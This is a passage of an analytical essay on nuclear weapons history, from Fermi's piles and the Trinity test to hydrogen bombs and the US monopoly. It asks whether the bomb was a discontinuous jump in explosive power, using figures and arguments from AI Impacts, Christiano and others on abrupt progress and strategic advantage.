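Scientists worked up to a self-sustaining chain reaction gradually. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and others began experiments at Columbia University in 1939 with "piles", stacks of uranium and graphite, and moved to Chicago in February 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Chicago Pile-1* (2016). Fermi's first large pile, in 1941, had a multiplication factor of 0.87. Purer materials and better arrangements brought the figure closer to the 1 needed to keep a reaction going. EBSCO's *Fermi Creates the First Controlled Nuclear Fission Chain Reaction* counts thirty preliminary piles before the one that worked. None of them could sustain a reaction, but the builders could use each one to measure how far they still had to go.

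The successful pile reached a multiplication factor of 1 on 2 December 1942. An assistant pulled out a control rod a little at a time while Fermi compared the readings with his calculations. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi announced that the reaction was self-sustaining. The pile's power was about half a watt, according to the history published by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's technical information office. It ran for four and a half minutes, according to Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015), so it released about 135 joules, slightly more than a medieval longbow gave an arrow. Two and a half years later, the first bomb released some 650 billion times as much energy as the pile had.

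The pile crossed the same threshold as a bomb, a multiplication factor of 1, without any jump in its output. An operator can keep a pile very close to this threshold, partly because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds after fission, which slows the growth of the reaction. This supports AI Impacts' view that the bomb's jump in power came mainly from the energy gap. The pile was an early form of nuclear technology with an immediate use, because larger piles could make plutonium. It would have been useless as a weapon, and because the work was secret, rivals saw no public demonstration of what was coming.

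The stock of fissile material also grew gradually. When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in the spring of 1943, its physicists had to measure the properties of uranium-235 and plutonium using minute quantities, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account that the American government released in August 1945. The laboratory received enough plutonium for a test only at the end of June 1945, and the test took place seventeen days later. For the managers, this was steady progress towards a known amount, but it produced no series of growing explosions because the laboratory immediately used the first batch large enough for a bomb to make one.

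Before risking that plutonium, the laboratory held a rehearsal on 7 May 1945, blowing up 108 tons of conventional high explosive in the New Mexico desert. Tubing threaded through the pile held a small amount of dissolved plutonium so that scientists could measure how radioactive material would spread. The rehearsal tested the instruments and the organisation. According to Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, it led to a deadline after which nobody could bring new equipment into the test area, to prevent last-minute damage to the wiring. The rehearsal could not test the weapon's principle, which was what had worried the MAUD Committee.

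The munitions ship that blew up at Halifax, Nova Scotia, in 1917 with more than 2,300 tons of explosives on board caused a larger explosion than the rehearsal, which the National Security Archive mistakenly calls the largest up to that time. The MAUD Committee had based its estimate of bomb damage on the Halifax disaster. The first nuclear test released about nine times as much energy as that explosion, and the factor runs into the thousands only when we compare energy per unit of weight. Frisch and Peierls's first estimate of 1,000 tons was smaller than the Halifax explosion, which had destroyed part of the city, but the prospect of carrying such an explosion in an aircraft was new.

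### Weaker weapons that the planners dropped

The Americans considered several weaker nuclear weapons during the war. One possibility was to use a pile, which worked on slow neutrons, as a bomb. It could have used ordinary uranium, avoiding the expensive separation of uranium-235. Smyth gives two reasons for rejecting it. The reaction was so slow that "only a feeble explosion would result", and a pile was usually far too big to transport. The Chicago pile weighed about 400 tons. A slow-neutron bomb would have been much heavier than TNT of the same explosive power and, unlike the first firearms, had no advantage to make up for its weaknesses.

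Another proposal was to scatter radioactive material from aircraft over enemy territory, without a nuclear explosion. *Report of the Uranium Committee*, which the physicist Arthur Compton's group prepared for the American government in 1941, listed this among the possible military uses of fission, and the group thought it might be the one the military could apply soonest. Such a weapon would have needed a working pile but no separated uranium-235, which makes it the best candidate for an earlier and easier nuclear weapon. The United States never used one in the war. Using one would not have prepared an enemy for the atomic bomb's blast, but it would have revealed that the Americans had a working chain reaction.

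Some physicists at Los Alamos, including Edward Teller, wanted to test the plutonium bomb first in a form that released very little energy, which would have been safer and might have saved material. In *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget* (1944), the laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, decided against relying on such tests ("implosion gadget" was the laboratory's name for the plutonium bomb). He wanted a test that released about as much energy as the final weapon, or at most about ten times less. He thought it would be much easier to predict an explosion equivalent to some thousands of tons of TNT than one whose nuclear energy was real but negligible.

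A very small explosion requires the chain reaction to stop at almost exactly the right round. Because the reaction multiplies with each round, a slight error in any of the underlying quantities gives either no explosion or a far larger one. Oppenheimer did not think that the laboratory's knowledge was good enough for such precision, or ever would be. His argument adds to claim (b). A weak bomb made poor use of scarce material, and a deliberately weak one might also have been harder to design, even though engineers usually find a small version easier to understand.

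Military requirements also set a minimum yield. By May 1944 the project was working under an instruction that a bomb must be equivalent to at least 1,000 tons of TNT. This minimum was a choice, and Captain William Parsons, who led the work on turning the device into a usable weapon, told Groves that it might need to change. He thought it would have to be lowered if Los Alamos could have three or more 500-ton bombs ready as soon as one 10,000-ton bomb. By the cube-root rule, three 500-ton bombs would damage about 40 percent of the area that one 10,000-ton bomb would. A commander might reasonably have preferred the smaller bombs for some targets, so a weaker bomb remained an option for a time.

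Smyth confirms that the best size was not obvious. Larger explosions do less damage per unit of energy, which favours many small bombs, but larger fission bombs get more energy out of each kilogram of material, which favours a few big ones. He also mentions the fear that a very weak explosion might not completely destroy the bomb, so the enemy could recover extremely valuable material that had taken the Manhattan Project several years to produce. Frisch and Peierls had thought this impossible. The fear was peculiar to this weapon, since an army loses very little by firing a poor cannonball.

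These decisions give some support to claim (c), that haste and circumstances made the builders skip a weak version, because planners considered weaker bombs and had wartime reasons to prefer strong ones. But the decisions do not show that anyone had found a weak bomb that was much cheaper, so people could later dispute whether it would have made sense to build one first.

### The first test

The scientists did not know whether their first bomb would be powerful by their own standards. In April 1945 Groves told the Secretary of War to expect the equivalent of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT from the plutonium bomb and 8,000 to 20,000 from the uranium bomb. By Wellerstein's account, expectations for the plutonium bomb ranged from a few hundred tons to about 5,000. The official best guess on 10 July, six days before the test, was 4,000 tons. Safety plans allowed for as much as 20,000.

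Scientists also ran a betting pool on the yield, and most of the guesses were low. Oppenheimer reputedly chose 200 tons, according to the Los Alamos history, or 300, according to Science Musings (1992), which follows the historian Richard Rhodes. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist in charge of the device's conventional explosives, bet on about 1,000 tons because, as he recalled in the Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties*, he had no confidence in the physicists' calculations. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, chose 8,000 and Teller about 45,000. Isidor Rabi, a consultant to the project, won with 18,000, which he took because he arrived late and all the low numbers had gone.

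The Trinity test took place before dawn on 16 July 1945. Fermi dropped slips of paper as the blast wave passed and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved, according to OSTI. *Revising Trinity* (Hutterer, 2022) gives the first official yield as 18,600 tons, and a new analysis of glass from the site recently raised the estimate to nearly 25,000. The result was about five or six times the best guess before the test. In his report, which the State Department has published, Groves called the test "successful beyond the most optimistic expectations of anyone", although Teller had expected a larger yield.

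The predictions help show how much the jump depended on the bomb working so well. The next table shows what each yield would have meant in a 10,000-pound bomb. The last column applies Grace's earlier rate of one doubling every 500 years.

| Prediction or result | Yield (tons of TNT) | Relative effectiveness factor | Years of progress at the old rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppenheimer | 200 | 44 | 2,200 |
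| Kistiakowsky | 1,000 | 220 | 3,400 |
| Official best guess | 4,000 | 880 | 4,400 |
| Bethe | 8,000 | 1,760 | 4,900 |
| Rabi | 18,000 | 3,970 | 5,500 |
| Result, by the long-accepted estimate | 21,000 | 4,630 | 5,600 |
| Teller | 45,000 | 9,920 | 6,100 |

If Oppenheimer's guess had been right, the bomb would have been a severe disappointment, with about a hundredth of its actual yield. It would still have been about twenty times as strong for its weight as any chemical explosive, a jump equal to more than two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. The builders thought their first bomb might be weak compared with later nuclear weapons, but none of these forecasts put it close to TNT. The alternative to a large jump was a complete failure, in which the conventional explosives scattered the plutonium without releasing any nuclear energy.

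A weak explosion, however, would have had much less military effect. Wellerstein estimates that a 500-ton bomb dropped on Hiroshima today would kill about 15,000 people, compared with more than 80,000 for a 15,000-ton bomb. The smaller bomb would leave much of the city standing. He thinks the Americans might still have used such a bomb, but probably not on one of the few cities they had reserved for atomic attack. They might have come to see plutonium bombs as smaller weapons for military bases and uranium bombs as weapons for cities. A bomb of intermediate power could therefore have appeared by accident in the summer of 1945, from the same project and at the same cost as the full-power one.

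Even after the test, the yield of the next plutonium bomb was uncertain. On 23 July Oppenheimer put the chance of less than optimal performance at about 12 percent, of a yield below 5,000 tons at 6 percent and of a yield below 1,000 tons at 2 percent, leaving aside component failure. He thought the same risk for the uranium bomb was small enough to ignore, although nobody had exploded one. It worked on a simpler principle, and the physicists could check more of it without a full-scale explosion. They also had little enriched uranium to spare, and a test would have used about two months' output. Groves had told the Secretary of War in April that he did not think a test necessary. The first uranium bomb exploded over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945.

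## After 1945: weaker nuclear weapons came later, and the hydrogen bomb came by stages

Weak nuclear weapons are possible, but they were developed after the strong ones. The first nine nuclear explosions, including those over Hiroshima and Nagasaki, each released roughly 15 kilotons or more (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The tenth, in Nevada on 27 January 1951, released about one kiloton. By 1962 American laboratories had exploded devices that released the energy of only a few tons of TNT, and the US Army had a nuclear weapon that a squad could carry on foot.

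Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, was the reader who objected to Grace's view that feeble nuclear weapons were not an option. His comment cites the army's weapon, the Davy Crockett, American experiments that release almost no nuclear energy, and a North Korean test so small that outsiders could not at first tell whether it was a failed nuclear bomb or a tunnel packed with ordinary explosives. These examples count against claim (a), that a weak version is physically impossible. Branwen suggested that a full-power bomb may have been easy enough to make, that uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and that the military had its own view of what it needed. His explanation mixes (b) and (c), and he did not conclude that the Manhattan Project should have started small.

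A reply to Branwen asked whether a weak nuclear explosive would have been significantly easier for the United States to make, or whether weak bombs look easy now only because the nuclear industry has since produced so much plutonium. Christiano answers in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* with claim (b), that making a bomb weaker saves almost nothing. Korzekwa answers with claim (c), that the builders skipped an easier test device because of their circumstances. We can test these answers against the weak explosions since 1945 only if we know whether each was a cheaper early form, a later refinement of a working weapon, or a failure.

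### Weak on purpose

In the last two weeks of October 1958, the United States was hurrying to finish a series of nuclear tests in Nevada before a moratorium began. It set off explosions of about 8, 37, 55, 90, 115 and 188 tons, along with others of between 1,300 and 22,000 tons. The weakest was only slightly stronger than the wartime Grand Slam, so there is no gap in total energy between the strongest chemical bombs and the weakest nuclear ones.

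During the moratorium, which lasted until 1961, the Los Alamos laboratory ran tests with even lower yields to find out whether an accident, such as a fire or an aircraft crash, could cause a nuclear explosion in one of its weapons. The laboratory's report *Hydronuclear experiments* describes the release of fission energy in these tests as "slight, but insignificant", when there was any at all. The nuclear yield was far smaller than that of the conventional explosive in the same device, according to Crawford (2025). Los Alamos still asked President Eisenhower and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, for permission, because some people might think the experiments broke the moratorium. The experiments revealed safety problems in several weapons, and the laboratory could not fix some of these problems until full testing resumed.

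These experiments checked weapons that already existed, so they were not an early form of the bomb. They also came after the United States had carried out nearly 200 nuclear tests. Oppenheimer had not trusted his laboratory to predict such small yields in 1944, but by 1960 it could run such tests routinely, guided by the results of many full-power explosions. This supports his view that a deliberately tiny explosion is harder to design than a large one.

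The US Army deployed the Davy Crockett from 1961 to 1971. Soldiers fired it from a jeep, an armoured carrier or a tripod to a range of up to four kilometres. Its warhead weighed about 51 pounds (23 kilograms) and yielded the equivalent of 10 to 20 tons of TNT. That total yield was small for a nuclear weapon, but weight for weight the warhead was still some 430 to 870 times as powerful as TNT.

The same is true of other small nuclear weapons. Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, compared the yields and weights of all the American weapons for which he could find figures. Large reductions in weight generally made a weapon less efficient, and small battlefield weapons were almost the only later ones that yielded no more energy per kilogram than the bombs of 1945. He quotes the weapon designer Theodore Taylor, who put the lowest figure for a pure fission warhead at about 0.0005 kilotons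 per kilogram, or 500 times the figure for TNT. Grace's argument therefore still holds for the measure that interested her most, explosive power relative to weight. Nobody seems to have fielded a nuclear weapon that was only a few times better than TNT by that measure, even after low-yield weapons became routine.

### What a weak bomb costs

Claim (b) predicts that giving up most of a bomb's power saves little money. The best evidence comes from Project Plowshare, an American programme begun in 1957 to use nuclear explosions for digging harbours and releasing natural gas. The Atomic Energy Commission told industry that making and firing such explosives in small numbers would cost about $750,000 for a fission device of a few tens of kilotons and about $1 million for a device of up to 5 megatons, or 5,000 kilotons. If the smaller device yielded 30 kilotons, a buyer who chose it would save a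 quarter of the price for an explosion more than 150 times weaker, and would pay $25 per ton of TNT equivalent instead of 20 cents.

Project Chariot, a Plowshare plan to blast a harbour in Alaska, is poor evidence that weak explosives were much cheaper to make. *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?* (Pell, 2023) describes the plan, which called for five hydrogen devices totalling 2.4 megatons. The planners later switched to smaller fission explosives and cut several million dollars from the cost. At the commission's prices, however, replacing five $1 million devices with five at $750,000 would have saved only $1.25 million, so most of the saving probably came from other parts of the project.

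The Davy Crockett was not cheap either. Brookings' *The Davy Crockett* puts the cost of making 2,100 of them at $540 million in 1996 dollars, excluding the warheads. That is about $257,000 each, or nearly $390,000 in 2014 dollars. AI Impacts estimates that twenty tons of TNT would have cost a little over $200,000. The comparison is rough, because the TNT figure includes no gun or casing, but it doesn't suggest that the army was saving money. It was paying for an explosion of that size in a package that a few soldiers could move.

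Fissile material was the main expense in 1945, so claim (b) depends, for the first bomb, on whether a weak one would have used much less of it. Later weak bombs could use much less. Encyclopaedia Britannica (1990) reports that some of the bombs tested in Nevada in early 1951 gave useful yields from less material than earlier designs had needed. The idea behind them dated from 1944, but the United States did not test it until more than five years after Hiroshima. Smaller bombs therefore saved material only after designers had improved the full-power one. Claim (b) was close to the truth for the builders of 1945 and became less true as they learned more.

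### Weak by accident

Several early weak explosions were failures. The second American weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California, fired its first test on 31 March 1953. It expected a yield of 1,500 to 3,000 tons but got about 200, and the explosion left part of the test tower standing. Such a failure proves that intermediate yields can occur, but not that a weaker bomb could have been built with fewer resources, because Livermore had used the resources needed for a much stronger one.

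North Korea is the only country whose first nuclear explosion was weak. It has announced six tests. Outsiders estimate the yields from seismic waves, and the estimates vary with assumptions about the rock and the depth of the explosion.

| Date | Estimated yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | Less than 1 |
| 25 May 2009 | About 2 to 5 |
| 12 February 2013 | About 6 to 16 |
| 6 January 2016 | About 7 to 16 |
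| 9 September 2016 | About 10 to 25 |
| 3 September 2017 | Well over 100, often put at 140 to 250 |

At first glance, this looks like the series of growing explosions that the Manhattan Project never produced, with yields rising more than a hundredfold in eleven years. The doubt that Branwen mentioned about the first test lasted only a week, until American intelligence announced that air samples contained radioactive debris and that the explosion had been nuclear, with a yield below a kiloton.

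But North Korea's first test was probably not meant to be so weak. The country had reportedly told China to expect about four kilotons, so most analysts regard the result as a fizzle. Even four kilotons would have been unusually low for a first test. North Korea later declared that it had used far less plutonium than the Nagasaki bomb contained. If that is true, its designers may have been saving scarce plutonium for other bombs, which would make the test a partial exception to claim (b). Or they may have been trying from the start to build a bomb small enough for a missile, which would make the test an attempt at an advanced weapon. In either case, North Korea was working sixty years after the first bomb, when much more was known about how to use less plutonium.

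The other countries that built bombs after 1945 offer a better test of claim (c). If the Americans skipped a weak version only because they were in a hurry, a country with more time might have started with one, but none did. The first Soviet explosion, in 1949, yielded 10 to 20 kilotons by Encyclopaedia Britannica's figures, or about 22 by more recent ones. Britain began with about 25 kilotons in 1952, France with more than 60 in 1960 and China with about 22 in 1964. India's first explosion, in 1974, reportedly yielded 15 kilotons.

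This counts against (c), though not decisively. All five governments knew that a full-power bomb worked, which the Americans had not known, and the Soviet Union had obtained the American design through spies, so all five had less to learn from a weak trial version. Several were also in a hurry to get a deterrent.

India's test fits the narrower version of Korzekwa's claim, in which the easier first device is larger and heavier but not much weaker. The Indian device was as powerful as a wartime bomb but was not yet a practical weapon. India described the explosion as peaceful and, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica, apparently did not stockpile weapons afterward. The United States had done something similar on a far larger scale in 1952, when it tested a hydrogen device that was not yet a practical weapon.

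### The Super

A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to start fusion, a reaction in which light nuclei join and release energy. Fermi and Teller discussed the possibility in September 1941. For the next nine years, most of those working on it had one design in mind, called the Super. Progress was slow after the war because, as the Nuclear Museum explains, nobody knew how to study the reaction in bulk in a laboratory. Participants at a 1946 conference at Los Alamos judged the design workable overall but did not estimate its cost or how long it would take.

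The Super looked even more like an all-or-nothing weapon than the atomic bomb had. If the fusion fuel failed to ignite, or ignited and then went out, the result would be an expensive fission explosion. If it kept burning, the bomb could be almost any size, because the main fuel, a heavy form of hydrogen, was cheap. Supporters spoke of 10 to 100 megatons, and many studies assumed about 40, according to Wellerstein (2026), in *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*. The Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* describes a weapon that would obliterate 100 or more square miles.

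The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, made the future of this long-term project an urgent question. Teller and others wanted a crash programme. The commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start one. On 30 October the committee advised against it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Six members called for an unqualified commitment never to build the Super. Fermi and Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join such a pledge.

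Moral objections were central to this advice. The six thought the Super might become a weapon of genocide. The technical part of the report is also one of the clearest statements of why some weapons might have no weak early form. The committee knew of "no experimental approach short of actual test" that would do much to show whether a given model worked. Further theory would help but could not settle the matter. The MAUD Committee had raised the same problem with the atomic bomb eight years earlier. The advisers still thought an imaginative and concerted national effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years.

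They wrote that builders could make smaller Supers once the method of starting the reaction worked, but that there appeared to be no chance that these would be "an economical alternative" to fission bombs. This is claim (b), applied to a weapon that did not yet exist. Fermi and Rabi added that the Super would be an advantage only if it released 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an ordinary atomic bomb. By the cube-root rule, that is about 20 to 100 times the damaged area, the same range that the majority gave.

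The Super compared so poorly with fission bombs because it needed tritium, which reactors had to make with neutrons that could otherwise have made plutonium. Nobody knew how much tritium each bomb would need. Wellerstein calculates that making enough for one Super would have meant giving up the plutonium for about three fission bombs on a very low estimate and about 160 on a high one. The entire American stockpile was then around 169 bombs. A small Super would still have needed this tritium to ignite, but would have provided little extra explosive power.

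Because the Super needed a full test, with a very large explosion, it would also be hard to perfect in secret. Fermi and Rabi thought that if countries pledged not to build it, even without inspections, others would very probably detect a violator's preparations once they reached the point of a test. By contrast, the Americans had used the uranium bomb in 1945 without testing it first.

President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue on 31 January 1950. Within months, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and his colleague Cornelius Everett calculated that the original design, the Super, would need an enormous amount of tritium, and more detailed calculations at Los Alamos confirmed their result. Fermi and Ulam then found that the main fuel would probably not keep burning. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, every important assumption about the original Super had been wrong.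 If the United States had started a crash programme for that design alone, it might have spent years on a weapon that never worked.

### Fusion in small amounts

Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different approach. Ulam's part grew out of a proposal for using fissile material more efficiently in ordinary atomic bombs. Their joint report is dated 9 March 1951, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* (2026). The first full test came less than twenty months later. By then fusion had played a small part in two explosions, both in May 1951. In the table, a "full hydrogen bomb" means one based on the 1951 idea, which builders could make as large as they liked.

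| Date | Country | Yield (kilotons) | Part played by fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | United States | 21 | None |
| May 1948 | United States | 49 | None |
| 8 May 1951 | United States | 225 | A small amount, as an experiment |
| 24 May 1951 | United States | 46 | A small amount, to strengthen a fission bomb |
| 1 November 1952 | United States | 10,400 | Full hydrogen bomb |
| Mid-November 1952 | United States | 500 | None |
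| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | 200 to 400 | Part of the yield |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | 15,000 | Full hydrogen bomb |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | About 1,600 | Full hydrogen bomb |

The test of 8 May 1951 was an experiment, not a prototype. A large fission explosion ignited a small quantity of fusion fuel and supplied most of the energy. Scientists had planned the test before the new idea appeared. According to Encyclopaedia Britannica, nobody had seriously doubted that the fuel would burn under such conditions, but the test also gave scientists a first check of part of the new approach. In the second test, a small amount of fusion raised the yield of a fission bomb. About 90 percent of American nuclear weapons in later decades relied on this technique. Fusion thus served to improve the atomic bomb as well as to make a much larger weapon possible.

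The 10.4-megaton test of 1 November 1952, code-named Mike, took place at Enewetak, an atoll in the Pacific. It released about 500 times as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb. The device weighed 82 tons, far more than any bomber could carry. This strongly supports the narrower version of Korzekwa's claim. Seven years after the war, with much more fissile material available, American scientists did build a first device that was useless as a weapon, giving up portability but keeping the power.

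Two weeks later the United States dropped a 500-kiloton fission bomb from an aircraft in the same area. It was about 24 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb and could already serve as a weapon, and it filled much of the gap in yield between the bombs of 1945 and Mike. North Korea said that it exploded a hydrogen bomb in 2017, and it may have done so, but the test's yield of 140 to 250 kilotons cannot prove it, because the United States got 500 kilotons from fission alone in 1952.

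The Soviet device of August 1953 is the clearest intermediate form of the hydrogen bomb. It was much more powerful than the first atomic bombs and much weaker than Mike. It combined fission and fusion and was small enough for an aircraft to carry. Soviet leaders called it a hydrogen bomb. Many American scientists later denied that it was a true one, because fusion supplied only a minor share of the energy and the approach could not easily reach very high yields. Both descriptions have some justification. The Soviet Union tested its successor, with a yield of about 1.6 megatons, 27 months later.

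Later programmes passed through similar stages. Britain's first attempt at a megaton bomb, in May 1957, yielded about 300 kilotons. Britain reached 1.8 megatons that November, five years after its first atomic test. China tested two fission bombs with some fusion in 1966 and a full hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first nuclear explosion. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968, eight and a half years after its first nuclear test. An intermediate stage can therefore give rivals little time to prepare. A rival that started preparing for a Chinese hydrogen bomb when China first tested partial fusion had about a year.

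Full hydrogen bombs could also partly fail, contrary to what the old Super had suggested. In April 1954 a Livermore design that was expected to yield about a megaton produced only 110 kilotons. The American test of 1 March 1954, by contrast, yielded 15 megatons when its designers had expected about five or six, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

### How large the jump was

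One commenter on Christiano's post called the hydrogen bomb another discontinuous jump, of one to three orders of magnitude. That is about right for yield. Mike was 500 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb, 46 times as powerful as the largest earlier test and 21 times as powerful as the 500-kiloton fission bomb that followed it.

The jump looks much smaller when measured in years of earlier progress. Between July 1945 and November 1952, the largest fission yield rose from 21 to 500 kilotons, which is about 4.6 doublings in 7.3 years, or one every 1.6 years. Mike's yield was another 4.4 doublings above that, which would have taken about seven more years at the same rate. For the first atomic bomb, the equivalent figure was more than 5,000 years, measured by power relative to weight.

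The post-1945 trend is a better baseline for the hydrogen bomb than the old rate for chemical explosives, which was one doubling every 500 years. At the old rate, the same 4.4 doublings would count as 2,200 years of progress, but that rate had ended in 1945 and nobody planning weapons in 1952 would have used it. Without fusion, the newer trend would probably have flattened, because fission bombs could not have kept growing. The 500-kiloton bomb was already close to the practical limit, and the largest known test of a mainly fission bomb, a British one in 1957, reached only about 720 kilotons. The hydrogen bomb removed that limit, so it was very important even though it was only a few years ahead of the trend.

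Mike's yield per kilogram was barely higher than that of the 500-kiloton fission bomb. Mike weighed 82 tons and yielded 10.4 megatons, or about 0.14 kilotons per kilogram. The fission bomb weighed about 3,900 kilograms, so it yielded about 0.13 kilotons per kilogram. The bombs dropped on Japan had yielded only 0.003 and 0.004, so most of the improvement since 1945 had come from better fission weapons. The 15-megaton device of March 1954 weighed less than 11 tons and yielded about 1.4 kilotons per kilogram, ten times as much as the fission bomb. At the previous seven years' rate of improvement, reaching that figure would have taken about four years longer.

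The energy sources help explain why the second jump was so much smaller than the first. By Wellerstein's figures, complete fusion of a kilogram of the usual fuel releases about 50 kilotons, only about three times as much as fission. Fission had released millions of times as much energy as TNT. The hydrogen bomb's fuel also had to be ignited, so if a threshold alone were enough to produce a jump of thousands of years, the hydrogen bomb should have shown one too. It did not, which supports Grace's view that the energy gap mattered more than the critical mass in 1945.

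The steps that followed were smaller than the first atomic bomb, but still large. Taylor put the highest yield achieved by any thermonuclear weapon at about 6 kilotons per kilogram. Korzekwa calculates that by 1960 some devices released 1,000 times as much energy for their weight as the first nuclear weapon. That is ten doublings in fifteen years, nearly as many as the eleven that separated the first atomic bomb from the best chemical explosive. The later improvement came through dozens of tests, many of which other governments could detect.

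## From the American monopoly to Iran: how suddenly a bomb changes a state's position

The first atomic bomb multiplied the power of explosives in an instant, but the United States needed about five years to gain a comparable increase in military strength, because at first it had hardly any bombs. The table gives the official count, which the Department of Energy (1993) declassified, alongside higher numbers from a reference work, *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* (Gartner).

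| Year | Bombs (official count) | Total yield (megatons) | Warheads (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 369 |

Gartner counts only strategic warheads that bombers could deliver, which should not exceed the whole stockpile, so the official count is safer to use. In both series, most of the growth came after 1947. The total yield of the American stockpile in 1947 was about a tenth of the roughly 2.7 million tons of bombs the Allies dropped in Europe during the Second World War, and it did not exceed that tonnage until 1949.

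Even the official numbers overstate what the air force could have used at short notice. In April 1947 the United States probably had parts for only seven bombs, none fully assembled, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. In mid-1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry an atomic bomb. All were B-29s, which could not fly from the United States to most Soviet targets and back, so they would have needed bases in countries such as Britain. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to make a simulated attack on Dayton, Ohio, and by his account no aircraft completed the mission as planned.

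In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed the likely results of a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. If everything went as intended, the committee expected the attack to kill as many as 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to do much to slow a Soviet advance into Western Europe.

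### What the early bombs cost

The cost of atomic explosions also took years to fall. AI Impacts gives these estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946: cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946: average, including development | $111,000 |
| Warheads in an American plan of 2013 | $400 |

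The $16,800 figure is based on what Charles Sweeney, the pilot on the Nagasaki mission, told an admiral who asked what his bomb had cost. Sweeney said about $25 million ($335 million in 2014 dollars). The $111,000 average comes from dividing the $20 billion cost of the Manhattan Project among the nine bombs that the United States had made by the summer of 1946, at 20,000 tons each. An average like this falls quickly as production grows. Divided by the total yield of the 1950 stockpile, the same $20 billion comes to about $2,100 a ton, although this leaves out what the government spent after the war.

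Cost per ton overstates the value of the early bombs, because larger explosions do less damage per unit of energy. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the air war, estimated in 1946 that 125 B-29s with 1,200 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same damage to Nagasaki. On Sweeney's figure, the atomic bomb cost about $280,000 for each ton of ordinary bombs it replaced. The saving was in aircraft, since a B-29 cost more than $600,000 in wartime dollars and 125 of them cost about three times as much as the bomb, though most would have survived the raid and could have been used again.

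In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compared the cost per death of nuclear bombing and firebombing. He took a figure of £5,000 per death from a thesis on firebombing and tentatively converted it to about $10,000. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and Christiano assumed that each of the two bombs used on Japan killed about 100,000 people, which also gives about $10,000 per death. He thought that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, nuclear bombing had become about ten times cheaper than firebombing.

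Both sides of his comparison are uncertain. If the thesis used wartime pounds, which were worth about four dollars, firebombing cost about $20,000 per death and the atomic bomb was already cheaper in 1945. On the other hand, 100,000 deaths is near the high end of the estimates for Hiroshima and above most of those for Nagasaki. The figure for 1950 also holds only if bombers could reach defended Soviet cities as easily as they had reached Japanese ones. Still, the comparison suggests that the bomb began as a roughly equal substitute for a large fleet of bombers and became much better over the next five years.

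### A four-year lead

Christiano concluded that nuclear weapons took about four years to build and another four to substantially overtake conventional explosives. He thought a four-year lead gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to impose terms on every rival. His best guess was that a two-year lead would not have been enough. He knew of no other technology where such a short lead would have mattered as much. He presented all this as a rough understanding and asked readers to correct it.

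The United States had almost exactly the lead he described, with a monopoly that lasted a little over four years, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. One commenter replied that the country did not and could not use its bombs to assert superiority over the Soviet Union during this time. Others added that the Soviet army could have responded to an attack on Moscow by overrunning Western Europe, that much of the Soviet nuclear programme was at secret sites, and that the United States would have disarmed itself by firing its whole stockpile in a first strike. One of them thought a decisive advantage would have required a ten-year lead.

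Christiano's defenders answered that the United States did have a decisive advantage and chose not to use it. Christiano himself suggested that the United States could have prevented the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The two sides partly disagree about what "decisive" requires. The findings of Harmon's committee strongly support the sceptics if the aim was to defeat the Soviet Union quickly, because its members assumed a successful attack with far more bombs than the United States had owned in 1947 and still did not expect a surrender. The committee did not examine whether a threat to destroy dozens of cities, repeated as the stockpile grew, could have forced Stalin to accept inspections or stop his programme. Nobody made that threat, so the history doesn't show whether it would have worked.

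The Americans also did not know how long their lead would last. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb was mid-1953. Groves had expected the Soviet Union to take up to twenty years. A government that expects to stay ahead for years has less reason to use its lead immediately. The monopoly had already ended when American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet test in September 1949.

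### Von Neumann's case for striking first

John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the Manhattan Project, favoured a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union as soon as possible, before the American lead disappeared. The best-known version of his view is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Even during the Second World War, he was confident that Soviet spies had obtained many details of the bomb. He thought that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would inevitably go to war with the United States, and that such a war would be far more destructive than one fought while only one side had the bomb.

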